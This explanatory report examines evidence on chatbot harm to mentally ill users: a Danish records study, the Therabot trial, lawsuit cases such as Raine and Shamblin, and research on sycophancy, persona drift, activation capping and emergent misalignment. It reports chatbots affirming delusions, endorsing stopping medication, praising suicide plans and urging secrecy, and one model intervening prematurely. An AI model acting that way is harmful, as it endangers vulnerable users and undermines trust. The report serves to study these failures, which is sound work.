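Olsen and colleagues, in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), searched the psychiatric notes of nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Worsening delusions were the most common problem, and others included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Some other patients had used chatbots in apparently helpful ways, such as to understand their symptoms.

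The 38 patients are about 0.07% of those whose records the researchers searched. OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania matches this only by coincidence, because it counts signs of illness among all users, while the Danish figure counts possible harm among psychiatric patients. The Danish figure could be too low, since a clinician who never asked about chatbots would have had nothing to write down. It could also be too high as an estimate of harm caused, because a patient who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot about delusions that would have worsened anyway. The notes show that psychiatrists are seeing such patients, but not whether the chatbot use was a cause or a symptom of their illness.

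A randomised trial can do that, because chance decides who gets the chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks and the rest joined a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point depression scale fell by an average of about 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and concerns about weight and eating also improved more with Therabot.

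This is good evidence that a chatbot can relieve symptoms, and it counts against any claim that talking to one about distress is inherently harmful. But the trial differed from ordinary ChatGPT use in the ways that matter most here. Clinicians helped write Therabot's training material, and staff monitored conversations and stepped in when necessary. The researchers excluded people with active suicidality, mania or psychosis, who resemble many of the users in the lawsuits. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list also tends to make the treatment look better, because people on the list receive no attention and may put off seeking other help.

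The trial's results also do not contradict the lawsuits. A chatbot could leave most users slightly better off and a few much worse off, and a trial of 210 people would probably miss a danger that affected one user in 10,000.

### What comparison would show

A count of suicides among chatbot users means little without an estimate of how many would have happened anyway. According to the plaintiffs' memorandum, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. If they died by suicide at the national rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year, about 9,500 would die each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 2%, that number would rise or fall by about 190, a change that national statistics would be unlikely to reveal.

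Comparing heavy users with other people would not show whether chatbot conversations harm mental health, because illness can itself increase use. Researchers could instead compare each person with their own earlier behaviour, which removes stable differences such as family history, but they still could not distinguish the effect of the conversations from an illness that was worsening anyway.

A better comparison would randomly assign consenting adults who show signs of distress to different versions of the same chatbot. For ethical reasons, every version would have to meet current safety standards. One version might also check earlier conversations for signs of danger or help the user contact a relative. Researchers would compare emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths, using medical records participants had agreed to share.

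Such a trial would need to be large. With the usual statistical standards, the number of people in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks of the outcome in the two groups. Suppose 1% of participants would normally need hospital treatment for self-harm within six months, and the safer version would reduce this to 0.8%. Each group would then need about 35,000 people. That is far more than most university studies include, but OpenAI estimates that more than a million people show explicit signs of suicidal planning every week, and it already runs A/B tests on its users.

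This trial would show which version is safer, but not whether either is better than no chatbot. To test that, researchers could recruit adults who do not yet use a chatbot, give a random group of them free access, and follow everyone's health for a year. Some people in the other group would start using chatbots anyway, which would make any effect harder to detect. Most participants would not be in crisis, so the study would again have to be very large for researchers to learn much about suicide.

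Even a reliable estimate of how much chatbots raise a risk on average would not decide an individual lawsuit. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the injury. In the simplest case, if chatbot use multiplies a risk by R, it causes (R − 1) ÷ R of the injuries among users, which is more than half only when R is above 2. A 20% increase in risk could injure thousands of people, but ChatGPT would have caused only about one in six of the injuries among its users. A family could still win with evidence from its own case, such as a chat log in which someone asks for help and the chatbot talks them out of getting it.

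According to National Law Review's commentary, the main dispute will probably be over discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, and plaintiffs will seek OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and records of known risks. Those documents could show what the company knew, but they would show how often ChatGPT harms people only if OpenAI had tracked what happened to users after their conversations.

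## How approval-seeking and harm avoidance interact across the cases

OpenAI's records may show what the company knew about these risks, but they are less likely to explain why a chatbot could both warn and encourage the same user within hours. Comparing the cases can at least rule out some explanations, because the cases differ in what the chatbot objected to, what it went along with and how long the exchange lasted.

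| Case | Refused or discouraged | Affirmed | Was the risk detected? | Length of exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man, Chai | Nothing reported | A life together in paradise | No sign of it | Six weeks |
| Sewell Setzer, Character.AI | Suicide, usually when he named it | "Coming home" to the character | When he used plain words | Ten months |
| Medication message, ChatGPT | Nothing reported | Stopping medication | No | Unknown |
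| Bowen Wan, ChatGPT | Nothing reported about the final plan | Stopping her epilepsy medicine and not telling her doctors | Allegedly took warning signs for recovery | Three years |
| Sam Nelson, ChatGPT | His early questions about drugs | Later drug combinations | Yes, it warned him about his breathing | About 18 months |
| Allan Brooks, ChatGPT | Nothing reported | His discovery and his sanity | Not by the chatbot | About four weeks |
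| Stein-Erik Soelberg, ChatGPT | Nothing in the public excerpts | Surveillance, and his mother's part in it | No, it rated his risk of delusion near zero | Unknown |
| Christian Faith Madison, ChatGPT | Nothing reported | Her prophecies, and death as her destiny | Possibly, since it denied that her death would be suicide | Six months |
| Adam Raine, ChatGPT | Suicide, with over 100 referrals by OpenAI's count | Secrecy, and his plan | Yes, by the chatbot, though the classifier missed the last photograph | Seven months |
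| Zane Shamblin, ChatGPT | Gave a crisis line after more than four hours | His decision to die | He stated it openly | One night, after earlier use |

Much of this evidence comes from the families' lawyers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and objects to how his parents' lawyers selected the chats. It has retired the versions that Wan and Nelson used, and it said it was reviewing the filings about Soelberg and Shamblin. Character.AI's maker settled with Setzer's mother, and the filings contained no admission of liability. Where this report says "nothing reported", the chatbot may still have given sensible replies, because lawyers and reporters have little reason to quote them.

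When a chatbot objected, the user had nearly always mentioned suicide or drugs. No objections were reported in cases where the user shared a theory, a suspicion, a prophecy or good news.

### Danger that is not in the request

The simplest explanation is that models learn to refuse recognisably harmful requests but not to avoid the harm they can do by agreeing with a user. If so, a model should do worse when a user hints at a danger than when the user states it.

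For *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), a clinician on the team wrote eight pairs of 12-message scripts in which a delusion grows until the user wants help acting on it. Both scripts in a pair began with the same three messages. After that, the user stated the delusion and the harmful intention openly in one script and disguised them as ordinary requests in the other. The researchers sent the scripts to eight models, and another model graded the replies.

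With the disguised scripts, the models confirmed more delusions, enabled more harm and offered help less often. In one pair of scripts about a messianic delusion that endangered other people, GPT-5's average score for enabling harm rose from 0.17 out of 2 when the user was open to 1.83 when he disguised his meaning. The models were also better at offering help for self-harm than for financial ruin, isolation or harm to others, which suggests that developers trained them mainly on the most familiar emergencies. Some of the disguised requests may have looked so ordinary that a careful person would have granted them too.

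This explanation fits the medication message, Brooks's theory and Setzer's talk of coming home, but not the last nights of Raine and Shamblin, who both made their intentions plain.

### Approval against safety in training

Training may also weigh approval against safety, as in the invented reward example for the April 2025 update. If so, pushing a model towards approval should make it less likely to avoid harm, starting where the danger is hardest to see.

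In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations between people and chatbots in which the chatbots' replies had been rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the content. The warm models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions more often than the originals, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief and 11.9 points when they said they were sad.

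The warm models agreed with false beliefs more often than the originals did, but they refused openly harmful requests about as often. The experiment therefore supports only half of the prediction, and warmth seems to have competed with accuracy more than with harm avoidance. The warm models learned by imitation, without any reward signal, so a model can become more agreeable without competing rewards.

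Findings differ on how much preference training matters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in open models and found it largely in place by the end of pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. On most tests, preference training added little or nothing. For every model, the four most sycophantic datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies can pass on sycophantic agreement even when the data look neutral. Both can be right, because the effect of preference training depends on which preferences a developer collects. OpenAI's account of the April update still points to users' ratings as a factor.

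ChatGPT's answer to Wan's last reported question is a problem for this explanation. Supporting her idea of restarting the medicine would have been both agreeable and more cautious, yet ChatGPT advised against it. Raine's last night is also a problem. If harm avoidance fails first where danger is least visible, it should have worked when he made his purpose plain.

### Long conversations

If long context weakens harm avoidance, chatbots should reply more carefully early in a conversation than later. Raine's logs fit this in part, and Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often when given a longer history. But Shamblin's case shows the opposite pattern, since ChatGPT gave him the crisis line only after more than four hours. Brooks's chatbot was already calling his ideas "incredibly insightful" near the start of their conversation.

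*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* also found that many models became more alert over time. The researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month, from a stressed and sleepless man who gradually becomes psychotic. Eleven models eventually began to treat his messages as possible signs of illness, and the other four never did. Of the eleven, three did so within six days, two more within two weeks, and six only from day 21. Claude Opus 4.1 made this change almost overnight.

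The man's later messages were also more alarming, so the study cannot separate the effects of length and content. It does show that a long history can give a model evidence as well as make it less cautious. Nicholls and colleagues saw the same in two of their five models. Length probably matters most when the chatbot has already agreed with the user and would have to take that back.

### Comforting and protecting

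The fourth explanation is that instructions to support users conflict with instructions to protect them. In its rules, OpenAI asked ChatGPT to stay in conversations about mental health and forbade it to enable self-harm. If these instructions conflict, we would expect models that comfort users more to protect them less.

The 30-day study only partly supports this, because one model evidently could both offer emotional support and advise the man to take a break from the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2.40 for support on a scale from 1 to 3 and gave this advice on 23 of the 30 days. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 2.45 but never suggested a break, although it consistently treated him as unwell from day 21. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested one on 24 and 28 days, but scored only about 1.1 for support. Human raters often disagreed about emotional support, so small differences in these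 scores mean little.

A chatbot can also intervene too early. On day 3, when the man had described only mild oddities, Claude Haiku 4.5 was already suggesting illness and telling him to stop talking to it, which the researchers call premature. A real user might have switched to a more agreeable chatbot.

Conflicting instructions cannot explain the Belgian man's death, because Eliza did not run under OpenAI's rules. They also do not explain ChatGPT's assessment of Raine's preparations well, because the assessment neither comforted nor protected him.

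The first explanation covers the most cases, but it doesn't explain the Raine and Shamblin cases or Nelson's last day, when ChatGPT apparently detected the danger and carried on. To explain these, researchers need to know what changes inside a model during a conversation.

### The assistant axis

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to traits or characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and its partners, looked for the direction that separates a model's usual character from all the others it can play.

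The researchers used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five prompts for every role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and for the model's default character, which they call the Assistant. The assistant axis is the Assistant's average minus the average of the roles. Evaluators, consultants and tutors lie near the Assistant's end, and bards, hermits and ghosts lie near the other.

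When the researchers moved the models' activations a moderate distance along this axis, away from the Assistant, the models more readily took on other identities. Qwen, for instance, wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. Pushing further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

The researchers then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing. They drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about whether they were conscious. Both subjects are common in the logs of people who came to harm.

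Lu and colleagues also tested whether drift is dangerous. They asked Qwen to play a role, recorded its position on the axis, and then made a harmful request. The further Qwen had moved from the Assistant, the more often it complied, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Position therefore accounts for only about 15 to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen complied more often as the demon. This suggests that moving away from the Assistant makes harmful behaviour possible but does not determine which character the model adopts.

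To test whether they could prevent the harm, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the assistant axis scaled to length one, h·v is the model's position along that axis, and τ is the minimum position. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

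Capping reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona by nearly 60%, without lowering its combined score on four tests of ability. The researchers also replayed a few long conversations with simulated users. In one, a user's family had become worried about his theory of AI consciousness, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality," much as ChatGPT had reassured Brooks. With capping, Qwen's reply was hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping its reply identified the message as a sign of serious distress.

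### What drift can and cannot explain

Drift explains some of the cases better than conversation length does. Lu and colleagues could predict a model's position fairly well from the user's latest message alone (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but could barely predict how far it would move from its previous position (R² of 0.10). A model can therefore return to the Assistant persona quickly when the subject changes. In one conversation, a few ordinary requests for explanations brought Qwen back from playing a broker of illegal information, and it then refused the next harmful question in half of the attempts.

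A similar reason may explain why ChatGPT alternated between warning Raine and encouraging him. It may have drifted when he confided in it and returned when he asked about something practical. This is speculative, because no outside researcher has access to GPT-4o's activations.

The same finding makes drift a poor explanation for the worst replies. Practical, bounded questions keep a model close to the Assistant, and Raine's question about his preparations was practical. ChatGPT seems to have answered it as a competent assistant would answer any technical question. Capping might have stopped it from telling him "You're not invisible to me", but there is less reason to think it would have stopped the technical help.

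Capping also keeps a model to its default character, which is useful only if that character is sound. The April 2025 version of ChatGPT flattered people who asked about cereal cafes and trolley problems, so its default was already too agreeable. The three models in the study were smaller than the leading commercial ones and did not reason before answering. A handful of replayed conversations is also too few to show how often capping would help.

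### Sycophancy and malice as separate directions

The assistant axis builds on an earlier Anthropic project, *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A persona vector is the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a single trait. According to the summary in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), an automated system takes a description of a trait, generates some replies that show it and some that don't, and filters them. The vector is the average activations for the replies that show the trait minus the average for those that don't. Adding the vector to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also track a model's position along the vector during training to detect unwanted changes.

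Chen and colleagues extracted separate vectors for sycophancy and for malice, which they call "evil". *Steering at the Source* (2026) extracts vectors for the same two traits. It defines evil as wanting people to suffer, out of malice and hatred, and sycophancy as putting the user's satisfaction first and emphasising praise and agreement. The definition of sycophancy doesn't require ill will, so a model could meet it while trying to be kind.

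Sycophancy may be more than one trait. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate directions in models' internal activations for sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, and could strengthen or weaken either without affecting the other. A company could therefore remove the compliments from its chatbot but leave the agreement, which would then be harder for users to notice.

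However, separate directions do not prove that the traits are independent. Kelkar and colleagues compared a sycophancy vector with the vectors for several roles, including a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Every role scored below 0.17 in absolute value, so the roles were nearly at right angles to sycophancy. Yet steering towards those three roles reduced sycophancy on average 68% as much as using the sycophancy vector itself in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. Random vectors also reduced sycophancy somewhat in Qwen, so part of the 98% may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

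*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found that in several models, the direction for sycophancy tended to point the same way as those for power-seeking and confidence, and away from those for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and willingness to accept correction. The pattern was clearest in Gemma and weakest in Qwen. This evidence suggests that sycophancy is distinct from worse traits but somewhat related to them.

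### One disposition or several traits

How developers should respond depends on whether the traits are linked. If a model has one overall disposition, good or bad, then flattery is a warning that it may behave badly in other ways too, and training against any one bad behaviour should improve the rest. If the traits are separate, developers have to test and correct each one.

The best evidence for a single disposition is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, included counterfeiting among its suggestions to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.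 Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also produced a broadly misaligned model.

The last two results are worrying for chatbots that learn from approval. Congratulating someone on stopping a medicine is bad advice that sounds kind, and the April 2025 update made such replies more likely. No public account of the update describes ChatGPT becoming malicious in general, as it should have if the laboratory result carried over directly.

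One reason may be that commercial training includes a lot of ordinary material. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, but half of the training data was ordinary chats. Only one model, trained on financial advice, became significantly misaligned in general, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. The two models trained on bad medical advice did not.

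General tests can miss a narrow fault, however. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in other data hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the harmful training. Williams and Carroll's models similarly looked normal on public tests while encouraging vulnerable users' addictions. A chatbot could therefore be harmless to nearly everyone and still respond badly to someone who describes a spiritual awakening.

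Models also go wrong in different ways, which a single misalignment score would hide. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations.

Au Yeung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between confirming delusions and enabling harm, which seems to suggest that one disposition underlies both. But the harmful request in each script grew out of the delusion, so a model that had accepted the delusion would be more likely to treat the request as reasonable. The two scores could therefore be correlated even if the underlying traits were separate.

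The cases fit better with the view that approval-seeking and harm avoidance are separate traits. Setzer's chatbot character begged him not to die, and ChatGPT gave Raine first-aid advice and suggested medical attention in the same weeks that it praised his plan. A malicious chatbot would have had no reason to do either. In the excerpts that the families' lawyers have published, the most dangerous replies are often the most affectionate. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment also fits this view, since warmth increased agreement without weakening refusals.

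The traits are probably separable but connected, and the assistant axis suggests one possible connection. As a model moves away from the Assistant, several of its habits weaken, including hedging and referring people to others, and the conversation then influences which character appears. With Madison the character was allegedly a God, and with Soelberg a fellow investigator. Both could be dangerous without being hostile to the user.

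### Could the chatbots simply have missed the danger?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that approval-seeking explains the harm. A model built to help will assist with a plan it doesn't recognise as dangerous, and it will sound encouraging because people who help usually do. On this view, poor judgement is enough to explain the harm.

Several cases support the sceptic. Approval-seeking isn't needed to explain Tessa's dieting advice, the answer that may have led a man to replace his table salt, or the emergencies that OpenAI's system missed in a medical test. In the 30-day study, four models never treated an increasingly psychotic man as unwell. Chandra and colleagues also found that a chatbot making random errors could lead simulated users into delusional spirals.

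Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment is the best answer to this because it changed the models' manner while leaving most of their knowledge intact. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold. Changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the training process alone does not explain the warm models' mistakes.

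That experiment concerned facts, and its results may not apply to recognizing danger. In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, several smaller models offered delusional users far less help than they offered other users. Yet when the researchers asked the models to assess the user first, the models rated distress as moderate in at least 88% of the most dangerous messages, whether or not the user had a delusion. When the open models validated a delusional user's feelings, they also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm 73 to 81% of the time. For users without a delusion, 28 to 38% of validating replies were unsafe.

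A sceptic could still fairly reply that those models rated the distress because the researchers asked them to, and that a model that can recognise danger when asked may not do so unprompted. The study therefore shows that the models could recognise the danger, but not that they did so when they answered.

GPT-5.1's behaviour is harder to attribute to a failure to recognise illness, because it described the man in the 30-day study as unwell without being asked and still never told him to step back from the chatbot. Even the four models that never recognised his illness became more emotionally supportive as he got worse, so they were evidently responding to something in his messages.

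In the lawsuits, the sceptic's explanation is weakest for Raine and Shamblin. Raine's chatbot told him it knew what he meant, and Shamblin stated his intention plainly to his. The explanation is more plausible for some of what happened to Nelson, because ChatGPT may not have connected his later symptoms with an overdose. The evidence on Wan and Soelberg could support either view.

A harmful reply does not prove that a model was seeking approval, even if the model recognized the problem. The models that wrote false notes about Tylenol also had the correct facts but followed instructions, and ChatGPT's technical reply to Raine looks more like that kind of obedience than flattery.

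OpenAI could test these possibilities on its existing logs. For each dangerous message, it could ask a separate copy of the same model to rate the risk, then compare the rating with what ChatGPT wrote. A low rating would point to poor judgement. If the rating was high, the company could rerun the message on versions trained to be warmer or colder, and on a version with explicit permission to refuse. If only the warmer version encouraged the user, the likely cause would be approval-seeking. If adding permission to refuse stopped the harmful reply, the likely cause would be obedience.
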